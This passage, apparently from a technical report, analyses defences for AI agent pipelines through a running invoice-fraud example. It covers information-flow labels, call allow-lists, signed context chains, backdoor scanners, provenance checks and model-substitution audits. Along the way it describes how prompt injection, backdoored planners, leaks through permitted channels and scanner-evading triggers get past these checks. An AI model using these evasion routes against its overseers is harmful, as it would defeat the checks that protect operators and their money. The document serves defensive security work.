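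On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, the adapted system with leading models kept at most 57% of the performance of agents that look at the screen before each step. Some small open models performed up to 19% better with the advance plan. In both cases, injected instructions could not add steps to a plan, because the system's structure prevents this regardless of the model's quality.

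### Labels that follow the data

A fixed plan controls the sequence of steps but not the values that pass through it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels each value. An integrity label is either T (trusted) or U (untrusted). A confidentiality label lists the people who may read the value. When two values contribute to a result, the result gets the stricter label:

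T ⊔ T = T, and T ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ means "combined with". The permitted readers of the result are the people who may read both values. A model's answer gets the combined label of everything in its input, because it is hard to tell which parts influenced the answer.

Before each tool call, an ordinary program checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to act and the important arguments are labeled T. It allows information to leave only if every recipient is among the permitted readers.

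With these rules alone, a single untrusted e-mail in the planner's input would block every later action. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results under names and hides their contents from the planner, as in the dual-LLM pattern. If the planner needs information from a hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. A yes or no carries only one bit, so a policy may accept it even when it comes from an untrusted text, and still reject free text.

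With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in AgentDojo. Without policy checks, practical attacks succeeded against every planner tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text from the planner is not enough on its own. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer. The protection depends on the planning model, system prompt, tool descriptions and user's messages being trustworthy, and on the labels and policy being correct.

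### Labels on the timber invoice

The furniture maker can apply the same rules to its payments. The timber invoice arrives by e-mail, so it gets the label U. The six fields in the extractor's record therefore also get the label U, even if the extractor has not been compromised. The purchase order and the list of confirmed accounts get the label T if the company's own program reads them directly.

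Suppose the payment step accepts an account number only if it has the label T. It then rejects the dishonest extractor's number, and the €18,600 stays in the company's bank account. But it would also reject the correct number from an honest extractor. An independent record has to confirm the number first, which a short program can arrange:

1. The program takes the order number from the extractor's record and finds the purchase order.
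2. It reads the vendor's name and the agreed amount from the purchase order.
3. It looks up that vendor's account on the list of confirmed accounts.
4. It compares the confirmed account with the extractor's number. If they match, it sends the confirmed number and the agreed amount to the executor. If they differ, it holds the payment for an employee.

The account number that reaches the bank therefore always comes from the list. The extractor's number only affects whether the payment goes ahead.

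Step 1 breaks FIDES's labelling rule. The program uses an untrusted order number to select the purchase order, so the selected order should also get the label U. The company has to make a deliberate exception, which it can justify because the extractor has so few options to choose from. With 64 open orders, the choice carries at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits. An arbitrary 20-digit account number needs about 66 bits, so the extractor cannot use the exception to name an account of its own.

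A malicious extractor could still return the number of another open order. The company would then pay the wrong vendor, but only an agreed amount sent to a confirmed account. Checking that the goods have arrived and that the order is still unpaid would reduce this risk further.

If the account numbers differ, the vendor may have changed banks, someone may have forged the email, or the extractor may have altered the number. An employee can find out by calling the vendor at the telephone number in the contract, since the one on the invoice is as untrusted as the account number there.

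This arrangement protects the payment from the extractor, the planner, the retriever and the checker, as long as the program runs after all four. The company still has to trust the people who maintain the list, the program and the executor. The executor's supplier is the hardest of these to avoid trusting because its module holds the bank credential. If the bank can restrict payments to a list of approved accounts, the company can have the bank repeat the check.

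### A fixed list of permitted calls

In another design, *PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026), an isolated planner reads the user's request and lists the tool calls it requires before the agent acts. A program then intercepts every call the agent makes. It approves calls that match the list exactly and blocks calls to tools that are not on the list. If the tool is listed but the parameters differ, a language model judges whether the difference is harmless.

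On InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt injection cases, PlanGuard lowered the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0% and blocked 1.49% of legitimate actions. To make the test harder, the agent was told to obey any command it found in a tool's output. Exact matching alone also stopped every attack, but it blocked 27% of legitimate actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. The model that judges parameters therefore makes PlanGuard usable, but it also becomes part of the trusted computing base.

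The perfect score on InjecAgent is little evidence that the timber payment would be safe. InjecAgent's attacks mostly try to make the agent use a tool that the user's task does not need, and the list blocks those calls. A dishonest extractor instead changes a value in a call that is on the list. The isolated planner has not read the invoice, so it cannot list the account number in advance, and the language model would have to judge every payment.

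For the invoice pipeline, the company could go further and replace the planner with an ordinary program. Every invoice needs the same steps in the same order, so a program can call the retriever, the extractor, the checker and the executor in turn. This would stop control-flow hijacking, because no model would choose which module runs next. The planner would be harder to replace in a travel assistant, where requests vary much more.

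### Signed context between components

A label is useful only if it survives each step between the extractor and the bank. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, September 2026) describes a case where it does not. A policy program approves a payment to a merchant identified by a short name. The adapter that converts the order into the bank's format then replaces the short name with the attacker's account number and signs the result. The valid signature proves that the adapter produced the order, but not that the account belongs to the merchant.

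CONTINUITY requires a chain of signed records from the original task to the final action. A trusted authority first signs a grant that sets limits on the task. If a component changes a protected field, a separate trusted source, such as a directory of merchants' accounts, must confirm that the new value corresponds to the old one. A value from an untrusted document needs a signed release, which permits that exact value in one field of one task. Finally, a verifier issues a single-use permit for the exact action, and the payment step checks it again before acting.

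The trusted computing base includes the directory, the verifier, the payment step and the parties that sign grants and releases. It excludes the planner, which Zheng and Yang assume may propose anything.

The tests covered 32 kinds of fault in each of four areas of work, including payments, with 20 variants of each, or 2,560 attacks. With the full system, none had a harmful effect, all 700 ordinary tasks finished, and all 200 ambiguous tasks were referred for further approval. The best incomplete system checked the policy and tied the permit to the final action but did not check what happened in between, and 65.6% of the attacks succeeded against it. The full process took a median of 7.17 milliseconds, excluding network and model time.

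Zheng and Yang, who founded the security company ZAST.AI, wrote both the attacks and the defence, and did not run a language model. The 20 variants of each fault follow the same template. The result of zero therefore shows that the program enforces its own rules in the cases they thought of. They say this result does not estimate the risk in practice.

In the invoice pipeline, the result would depend on who signs the release for the account number. If an employee calls the vendor before signing, the false number does not reach the bank. If the consultancy lets the extractor's developer sign instead, CONTINUITY would send the false number to the bank with all the required signatures valid.

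### A dishonest planner or integrator

IsolateGPT, CaMeL, FIDES and PlanGuard treat outside content or apps as untrusted but treat the planning model as trusted, so a backdoor in that model can defeat them. In FIDES, for example, the planner's input normally has the label T (trusted) because it contains only the system prompt and the user's request, and anything the planner writes from that input gets the same label. A backdoored planner could insert the attacker's account number into a payment call, and the policy check would accept it as trusted.

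Isolation still makes such a backdoor harder to trigger. A planner that never reads invoices cannot react to a mark in one, so the trigger would have to appear in the date, the standing instructions or a user's request.

FIDES's rule could be changed to cover this case by giving each model a label of its own:

label of the answer = label of the input ⊔ label of the model

An operator that distrusts the planner's developer would give the planner the label U, and no value the planner writes could reach the bank without independent confirmation. This works for invoice values because the company has records that can confirm them. The same rule would block most of a general assistant's actions.

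A dishonest integrator is harder to defend against. The consultancy would normally write the policy and assign the labels, so it could mark the extractor's output as trusted with one line of configuration. It could also alter the planner's chat template, which adds text after the labelling program has examined the messages, so the added text would have no label. The furniture maker can reduce this risk by keeping the payment policy short and having somebody other than the consultancy write it.

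### Designs that distrust the reasoning model

Fokou's Parallax, published in April 2026, assumes that an attacker already controls the reasoning model. The model runs in a process that cannot open files or use tools. It can only propose actions to a separate engine, which checks them and carries out those it approves. The engine first applies fixed rules, then searches for dangerous patterns and runs a small classifier trained on prompt injections. It can pass unclear cases to a second language model and, as a last resort, to a person.

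In preliminary tests, three instruction-trained models refused every harmful request even without the engine. Fokou therefore bypassed the model and sent 280 harmful actions and 50 legitimate ones directly to the engine.

| Setting | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

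These figures are probably better than an operator should expect on new attacks. The first version of the rules missed some of the test cases, and Fokou added rules until it caught them. The sample of legitimate actions is also small, and no false alarms in 50 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6%.

Parallax moves trust from the reasoning model to the engine. Fokou acknowledges that the engine is a single point of failure. The engine also contains a language model, which decided 73 of the 280 harmful cases. That model sees only the proposed action, without the conversation, so hostile text elsewhere cannot influence it, but it also cannot use the context to judge the action. A payment to the wrong account looks like any other payment order, and Parallax's labels record how secret data is, not whether it is reliable. Without a specific rule about confirmed accounts,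 Parallax would probably let the altered timber payment through.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, also treat the model as the adversary, but they use logic to check its actions. Their system, ePCA, translates each proposed action into a formula, and a solver checks whether the action could break a fixed set of safety rules. For payments, one rule might be

amount already paid today + new amount ≤ daily limit

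Such a rule would stop a model that split a large forbidden payment into several small ones, because the solver checks the total. The check is ordinary constraint solving, although the paper relates the method to Gödel's and Turing's theorems on the limits of logic.

In a test of multi-step money transfers, no attack succeeded and ePCA blocked no legitimate action. The core calculation averaged 0.44 milliseconds. In a simulated attempt to steal company data, the agent gave up after 12 rounds. The researchers designed both scenarios themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well such rules would cover a real company's work. The trusted computing base includes the solver, the safety rules and the translation into logic. If the translation left out the account number, the solver could approve a payment to anyone.

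Removing the planner from the trusted computing base does not remove the integrator from it.

| Design | Could a backdoored planner cause a forbidden action? | Who else could defeat the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| IsolateGPT | Yes | Whoever runs the hub and its computer |
| CaMeL | Yes, within the interpreter's limits | Whoever writes the interpreter and its limits |
| FIDES | Yes | Whoever assigns the labels or writes the policy |
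| PlanGuard | Yes | The developer of the model that judges changed parameters |
| CONTINUITY | Not without a valid chain of signatures | Whoever signs grants, releases or directory entries, or runs the verifier |
| Parallax | Only if the engine misjudges the action | Whoever builds the engine or supplies its language model |
| ePCA | Only if the rules or the translation miss it | Whoever writes the rules or the translation |

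In a small company, the integrator would probably fill most of the roles in the last column. The later designs therefore protect the furniture maker much better from the planner's developer than from its own consultancy, unless the furniture maker assigns some of these roles to another party.

### False content and leaks through permitted channels

A module can do harm without breaking any of these rules if false information leads to a permitted action. Foerster and colleagues describe one form of this, which they call "branch steering". If a plan includes a branch for closing a cookie notice, an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement. The model that reads the screen reports the fake notice's position, and the agent clicks on it and ends up on the attacker's website, even though every step was in the plan. In the invoice pipeline, a dishonest checker could similarly reject a competitor's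 invoices, because rejection is one of its two permitted answers.

Confidential information can also leak through the choice of action. FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which covers the direct copying of confidential data to a place where outsiders can see it, but not what outsiders can infer from the agent's choice and order of tools. If an agent reads a confidential credit report and then orders either normal or express delivery, the courier learns one bit of information about the report. Full non-interference would prevent this, but in practice it would bar the agent from making outside calls after reading anything confidential.

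A module can leak a 20-digit account number in 67 yes-or-no answers, so a policy that allows single bits to pass should also limit their total. Free-text fields can leak much more. If the executor's payment order includes a free-text reference, a malicious module could put a paragraph of the company's files in it. Having the company's own program generate the reference from the order number would close this channel.

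### The cost of approvals

Designers often leave doubtful cases to a person, but a person who sees too many will start approving them without reading them. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and give it as a reason to prefer fixed rules. The number of approval requests depends heavily on the rule. At 300 invoices a month, a system with Parallax's 36% false-alarm rate would stop 108 legitimate payments. If 2% of invoices have a new or changed account number, the labelled design would stop six, which an employee could reasonably check by telephone.

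Software that learns which requests an employee usually approves could reduce the number further. Fokou warns that an attacker could train such software with a series of harmless requests before sending a harmful one. A dishonest vendor could do this to the furniture maker by first changing its bank account several times for legitimate reasons.

### Redundant checkers from different suppliers

An operator can also add a second checker from another supplier, so that a false record has to get past both. The benefit depends on how often they fail together. Suppose each checker misses a share m of false records, and the correlation between their misses is r. The probability that both miss the same false record is

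m² + r·m(1 − m)

If two checkers each miss 10% of problems, both miss 1% when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%, so the second checker catches only 45% of the problems the first one misses, rather than 90%. A vote among three extractors depends on independence in the same way.

Experiments with hostile text suggest that models from different suppliers often share weaknesses. Lupinacci and colleagues found that malware commands worked on every model they tested when another agent passed the commands on, and Fogel and colleagues misled nearly all the models they tested with a hidden instruction. Neither experiment measured how often two checkers miss the same false record, but both make it risky to assume that checkers will fail independently when the same hostile text reaches them.

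Some evidence from images points the other way. Foerster and colleagues cite research in which images altered to deceive one model seldom deceived another, and they used a second model to check the first one's reading of the screen. But they also built an attack on this defence, in which small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the first model give a false position with a plausible explanation. Because the second model checks the first one's output, an attacker who can make that output convincing may not need to deceive the second model separately.

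An operator can measure how correlated two checkers' ordinary errors are. The furniture maker could give both checkers the same 1,000 false records and count how many each misses and how many both miss. This test would not reveal a backdoor with a secret trigger. To assess that risk, the company would need to know whether the two suppliers share an owner, base model or training data.

Parallax blocks an action if either its pattern rules or its classifier flags it. This catches more attacks than either check would alone, but it also produces more false alarms. In the maximum-security setting, the classifier caused 14 of the 18 false alarms. Under the same rule, two independent checkers that each reject 5% of legitimate payments would together reject 9.75%.

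Checkers also need independent information. A second checker that reads only the extractor's record has no more evidence about the account number than the first. A second extractor that reads the original invoice would expose the first one's alteration, but both would copy a false number from a forged invoice. The list of accounts confirmed by telephone can expose both the alteration and the forgery, because neither the extractor's developer nor the sender of the e-mail supplied the numbers on it.

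## Auditing components and proving where they came from

The list of confirmed accounts protects payments, but most of what modules do can't be checked against such a list, and the furniture maker would rather avoid installing a tampered extractor. Before installing a component, an operator can ask who made it, whether anyone has changed it since, what it contains and how it behaves. Answering each question takes a different method, and a reassuring answer to one is weak evidence about the others.

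| Question | Methods | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who made it? | Signatures, build records | Whether the maker is honest and competent |
| Has anyone changed it? | Hashes, pinned versions | Whether it was sound to begin with |
| What does it contain? | Bills of materials, scanners for malicious code | What the weights will make a model do |
| How does it behave? | Sandboxed runs, backdoor scanners, comparison with a reference model | What it does under conditions that nobody tried |

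### Hashes, signatures and pinned versions

A hash is useful only if the operator gets it from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Someone who can replace the extractor's weights on a download page can usually replace the hash listed next to them. If the developer signs the hash, the attacker also has to steal the developer's secret key, and the operator needs only one genuine public key to check the signatures instead of a genuine hash for every file.

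A model usually consists of many files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool that hashes every file in a model's folder, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The signature covers the chat template as well as the weights, if the template is in the folder. It is less useful for compressed copies, because compression changes the weights and therefore their hashes. The original developer's signature no longer matches, and whoever made the copy can sign only as its packager.

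Operators can also pin a component by telling the installer to accept only one exact version. In March 2026, pinning protected companies from malicious LiteLLM packages. Pinning works best with a hash, because some registries let a publisher replace the files behind a name or version number. *Cloak and Detonate* (2026), a study of malicious agent skills, recommends recording a skill's hash when a scanner checks the skill and comparing the hash before each run. This would catch skills that turn malicious after installation but also break skills that update themselves.

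A pinned component doesn't receive security fixes until somebody approves a new version. The furniture maker also can't pin the weights of the planner or the checker, because those models run on the laboratories' machines. It can ask for a dated version by name, but it has to trust the laboratory and the router to supply it.

### Build records and bills of materials

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for recording how a file was made, which a signature doesn't show. The service that builds a package records which source code it used, what process it ran and the hash of the result. At the standard's first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service must also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the people who run the builds.

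A provenance record could have exposed the malicious LiteLLM packages, which apparently bypassed the project's release process and so would have had no valid record from it. But this protects only users whose installers require a record.

Build records are weaker evidence for models than for ordinary software. A customer can sometimes check a program's build record by rebuilding the program from source and comparing the hashes. Repeating a training run costs far more and rarely produces exactly the same weights, so the customer mostly has to trust whoever ran it. Even an accurate record can list a dataset that nobody has noticed is poisoned.

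A bill of materials lists a product's components. The two common formats for software, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also describe models and datasets. A good bill of materials for the extractor would name its base model, adapter, training data, chat template and code libraries. Qi and colleagues recommend bills of materials and signed components partly because they speed up incident response. If somebody discovers a backdoor in a base model, every company with a bill of materials can check at once whether it is affected.

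The list would also help the furniture maker choose its three extractors for the vote, because it would show whether any of them share a base model. But the supplier usually writes the list, and a dishonest one can leave something out.

### A malicious update with a valid signature

In 2020, up to 18,000 customers of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, installed an update that contained a backdoor. Attackers had broken into the company's build system and added the backdoor before the company signed the update. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that SolarWinds had signed the update and that nobody had changed it afterwards. A dishonest extractor developer can produce the same result without a break-in by signing its own backdoored model.

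Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that agent programs should keep signatures and trust separate. In his scheme, each skill has a signed manifest listing the actions it may take, together with one of four verification levels. An unverified skill needs approval for every irreversible action, even if its signature is valid. The second level requires a trusted signer to examine the skill and vouch for its list of actions. The third also requires the skill to pass adversarial tests, and the fourth, which Metere calls aspirational, requires a formal proof. The program also rejects an older signed version once it has encountered a newer one, so an attacker can't bring back a version with a known flaw.

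Metere sketches a way to test the scheme but gives no results, and his company makes the software the scheme is based on. The central test checks whether the side effects of a run exactly match the approved actions in the log. If an employee approved the payment of €18,600 without noticing the false account number, the payment would pass this test because it would match its log entry.

### How well scanners find malicious tools

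Signing a component doesn't involve examining its contents, so many operators also run a scanner. In *MalTool*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how well six scanners work on tools for agents. They had language models write 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours such as stealing files, deleting records or overloading the processor. They also hid these malicious functions in 5,727 real tools that still worked as advertised. To measure false alarms, they used another 4,846 real tools from 1,147 code repositories.

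The detection rates below are averages over the 13 behaviours, and the false-alarm rates are averages over the repositories.

| Scanner | Small malicious tools found | Real tools with hidden malicious code found | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus products | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Semgrep, which applies rules to source code | 1% | 43% | 17% |
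| AntGroup MCPScan, which uses a language model | 15% | 37% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner, which uses a language model | 30% | 37% | 0.6% |
| Tencent A.I.G, which uses a language model | 41% | 37% | 38% |
| Bandit, which applies rules to source code | 59% | 86% | 63% |
| An alarm from any of the six | 74% | 92% | 66% |

AntGroup's and Tencent's scanners flagged real tools at about the same rate whether or not they contained malicious code, so an alarm from either is weak evidence of malicious code. Bandit flagged 86% of the malicious repositories, but also 63% of the harmless ones. To check whether such alarms were false, Hu and colleagues read 200 of the tools that the combined scanners had flagged and found nothing explicitly malicious.

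The combined scanners had a reported accuracy of 81.4%, the best in the study. But 86% of the test cases were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have been 86% accurate. If the combined scanners were used in a marketplace where ten of 1,000 tools have hidden malicious code, they would find about nine of the ten and raise roughly 650 false alarms.

Cisco's scanner seems the most useful of the six for that marketplace, where it would find about four of the ten and raise around six false alarms. Among the small malicious tools, it found at least 93% of those that sent data to an outside server, misused credentials or downloaded a program, but no more than 9% of those with any other behaviour. The 13 behaviours don't include returning a false answer, so the study provides no evidence that any of these scanners would detect a tool that altered account numbers.

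### Running a skill to see what it does

Attackers can disguise a malicious skill's files without changing what the skill does. In *Cloak and Detonate*, this lowered a Cisco skill scanner's detection rate on real malicious skills from 98.6% to about 10%. The paper therefore proposes running each skill and watching its effects.

Its system, SkillDetonate, gives the skill to an agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can do no harm. Another program records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it contacts. If the agent opens a file that would normally contain a password, it gets a marker instead. The system raises an alarm if anything derived from the marker goes to an address not on an approved list, or if the skill installs an untrusted program or writes outside its permitted folders. Some skills write new instructions for the agent while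 they run, and the system has the agent follow those too.

SkillDetonate detected 96.7% of synthetic attacks, averaged over skills in their original form and two disguises. It also detected 87.3% of 622 malicious skills collected from the wild, and the disguises made little difference. It wrongly flagged benign skills in three of 150 tests (2%). These tests apparently covered only 50 skills in three forms each, so the true rate could be several times higher.

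The collection originally had 703 real-world skills, but the researchers left out 81 because they couldn't reproduce the harmful effect in their sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate would have been about 77%.

Removing either of the system's two main features made it less accurate. Without the markers, the false-alarm rate rose from 2% to 16%, because benign skills also open sensitive files and use the network. Without the step that follows newly written instructions, the detection rate for skills with one of the disguises fell from 95.3% to 30%.

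Most misses happened because the agent read the malicious instruction and did not follow it. Others happened because a server or account that the skill needed no longer existed, or because the run exceeded 15 minutes. The first cause is hard to remove, since an agent on a customer's computer may follow an instruction that the agent in the sandbox ignored. A skill can also try to detect the sandbox.

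A test takes about two and a half minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for the Cisco scanner, so one machine would need 19 days to test the 10,700 skills that ClawHub had in February 2026. A 2% false-alarm rate would leave around 200 skills for a person to examine, which seems manageable for a marketplace.

### Backdoor scanners for open-weight models

A sandbox would not expose a backdoored extractor unless the test invoices contained the trigger. Backdoor scanners examine the model itself, so they need its weights. In February 2026, Microsoft published research on backdoor detection. Its announcement, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

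Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner first gets the model to repeat memorised text. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and ranks them by how strongly they affect the model's outputs and its attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier words it uses. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

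Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behavior without the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a large set of other prompts and examines those on which they differ most.

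A third approach examines the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the model's early layers for each token in its vocabulary. Many of these changes occur in any fine-tuned copy of the same base model, so the method compares the suspect with several clean copies and picks the token whose change stands out most.

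| Method | What the auditor needs besides the suspect's weights | Triggers tested | Result on backdoored models | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing else | Mainly fixed phrases | Detected 36 of 41 with a fixed response, and found working triggers for most of six that write insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A trusted model and varied test prompts | Fixed phrases, topics, tone, two conditions in one prompt | Ranked prompts related to the trigger above chance in all eight | No rate, because the method gives no verdict on a model |
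| Khilar | The base model and about five clean fine-tuned copies | Fixed phrases | Named part of the trigger in 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 clean models, in a separate test |

The first row's figures come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Even so, the scanner could be useful against the kind of backdoor it was built for. If the extractor has a 1% chance of containing such a backdoor, and the scanner misses 12% of them, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.1%.

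A dishonest developer can avoid that kind of backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried Microsoft's method on one of their own models, whose backdoor was triggered by meaning rather than a fixed phrase, and found only weak signs of memorised examples. *MetaBackdoor*, by Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, describes triggers that depend on the positions of tokens and require no change to the text, so a scanner that looks for a suspicious phrase would not find one.

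The method of Haselhorst and colleagues covers more kinds of trigger, but it gives the auditor a list of prompts to interpret. They scored the list from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the most relevant groups of prompts come first. The list scored 0.62 for the model with two conditions in one prompt, compared with 0.31 for a random order, and 0.40 for a backdoor triggered by a literal phrase, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

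These scores may be somewhat generous, because Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups of test prompts close to the triggers by hand. They argue that they could not have tailored the prompts to any backdoor, since the model that wrote them knew nothing about the triggers. They also argue that any large collection would contain prompts close to the triggers, which is plausible for popular topics but much less so for an odd mark on an invoice.

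Khilar's method is the easiest to defeat. When the attacker made evading the scanner's measurement a training goal, the method found none of the triggers, although the backdoor still worked every time. The successful tests used models with fewer than 500 million weights. Khilar also cites research in which a related method for detecting poisoned adapters became much less reliable as models grew. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at 1.5 billion weights, but at 7 billion it rated a poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

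Finding the trigger also doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

An operator can instead screen each input while the model is in use. *LoRAScan* (2026) describes a detector for adapters that rejects inputs likely to contain a trigger. In tests on 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs, it classified more than 96% of each kind correctly. At 300 invoices a month, that could mean up to ten false alarms, about as many as an employee could check by hand. The tests used published types of backdoor, so the results may not hold for one designed to evade LoRAScan.

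The same doubt applies to other scanners. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes PEFTGuard, which learns to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights, and reports that an attack on other people's adapters later made it ineffective. The survey also covers BAIT, which looks for a planted response instead of a trigger. It tries many possible first words and checks whether any leads to an unusually predictable continuation. This might in principle work for an extractor that always inserts the same account number, but it doesn't work when the harmful response varies with the input.

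A clean result from any of these scanners is therefore weak evidence that a component is safe if its developer knows which scanner the customer will use. The theoretical limits on detection make it unlikely that a better scanner will remove this weakness entirely.

### Whether a hosted service runs the promised model

The furniture maker can't scan the planner or the checker because it doesn't have their weights. It may not even know which model it is using, since a provider or a router could save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one.

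Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the promised model, using the same prompts. Let x and x′ be answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ answers from the service, and k a score for how similar two answers are. The test estimates

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

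where E means the average and MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. If the service runs the promised model, answers from the two sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do, and the result is close to zero. A clearly positive result means that the models, or their settings, differ.

With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical substitution or alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Compression, different software or an undisclosed setting could also cause such differences, so the results don't prove that the eleven services committed fraud.

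The test needs a trusted copy of the model, which the public doesn't have for closed models such as the furniture maker's planner. A customer can only compare the service's answers with its earlier ones, or a router's answers with those from the laboratory's own service. The second comparison is worth making because it could expose a router that substitutes models.

A dishonest provider can also substitute a model for only a random share λ of requests, which shrinks the MMD to λ times its full value and MMD² to λ² times. At λ = 10%, the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers to detect the substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several ways of auditing services against such strategies in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that methods using only the text of the answers had trouble with compressed models, random substitution and providers that recognised the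 test. The probabilities a model assigns to each token are better evidence, but many services don't reveal them.

Some methods need the provider's cooperation. *Towards Computational Provenance* (Belay, 2026) cites SVIP, in which the provider returns processed information from inside the model so that a customer can check which model ran. All these methods establish at most which model ran, so a service that faithfully runs the promised model passes even if that model has a backdoor.

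### Signed outputs from modules

Even a customer who knows which model ran may be unable to prove later what that model wrote. Suppose the furniture maker discovers that €18,600 has gone to a stranger. The extractor's developer says its module returned the right account number and the router must have changed it. The router's owner denies this.

Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose a way to settle such disputes. The company that hosts a module runs a program outside the model that hashes each output and signs a record containing the hash. The record also includes the company's name, the module's identifier, an expiry time, a single-use random number and a reference to the module that assigned the task. The model has no access to the signing key and can't fill in the record.

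The recipient looks up the company's public key in a list of approved companies, checks the signature and the expiry time, and computes the hash of what it received. It rejects the output if

hash(output received) ≠ hash in the signed record

or if somebody has used the same random number before. A router that changed the account number would cause the hashes to differ. A router that sent last month's record again would fail the check for reuse.

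The records also form a chain that shows which module gave work to which. Each record includes the number of steps before it, so a recipient can tell if one is missing. When a task passes from one company to another, both can sign the handover. If the second company's signature were enough, a thief who stole its key could falsely claim that the first company had assigned a task. Requiring both signatures lets the recipient reject that claim, unless the thief has both keys.

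Liu and Yu altered chains of records in 27,000 ways, and their program rejected every one. They rightly describe this as a test of the program, not a measure of its security, because they chose the kinds of alteration themselves. In a small working pipeline with a local language model, all 30 tasks with handover signatures passed the checks. Tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 without any signed records.

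In the invoice dispute, if the router altered the number, the record doesn't match and the payment never happens. If the extractor wrote the false number, its host signs that number and the record passes every check. The signature proves that the host released this output, but not that the output is correct. Liu and Yu say that their method records harmful outputs without preventing them. The furniture maker would still lose the money, but the developer could no longer blame the router.

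The developer could still claim that the invoice it received already had the false number. The record has no separate field for a hash of the input, so the company should keep the original invoice and have the planner include the invoice's hash in its signed output. Belay mentions a method called AEX that links each response from a service to the request it answers, which would address this directly.

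The method also relies on the host's signing program, the list of approved companies and the program that checks the records. If the furniture maker runs the extractor on its own machines, it is the host, and the signature proves only that its own system released the output.

Trusted hardware can add evidence about what ran on a supplier's machines. Some processors can keep a program in a protected area designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or changing it, and then sign a statement of which program and model they loaded. An operator could compare this statement with the hash of a version it has tested. Slalom, which Belay cites, uses a small protected area to check calculations done on a faster, untrusted processor. The customer has to trust the chip's maker, and researchers with physical access have broken the protection of several such products. The protected area also wouldn't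 stop a backdoored model from working as its developer intended.

### Guidance and legal duties

Most guidance on these practices is not legally binding, including that of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. Its list of the ten main risks for agent applications, published in December 2025, includes supply-chain vulnerabilities. OWASP recommends signed components, bills of materials, pinned versions and sandboxes for prompts and tool descriptions as well as code.

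NIST's guidance is also voluntary. A 2024 supplement to its framework for secure software development advises companies to verify the integrity and origin of models before using them, and to scan and test them. The supplement also covers datasets, adapters and configuration settings, which are parts of the extractor that an operator might overlook. In May 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its American and foreign partners published guidance on AI data that recommends tracking where data came from, checking hashes and signing approved changes. A customer can make such recommendations binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

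The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 25 divides these duties along the supply chain. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's legal duties. If the consultancy adapted the invoice pipeline to rank job applicants, it would probably become a provider.

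Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model. Article 15 requires protection against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components, where appropriate. Neither article requires a particular signature format or scanner.

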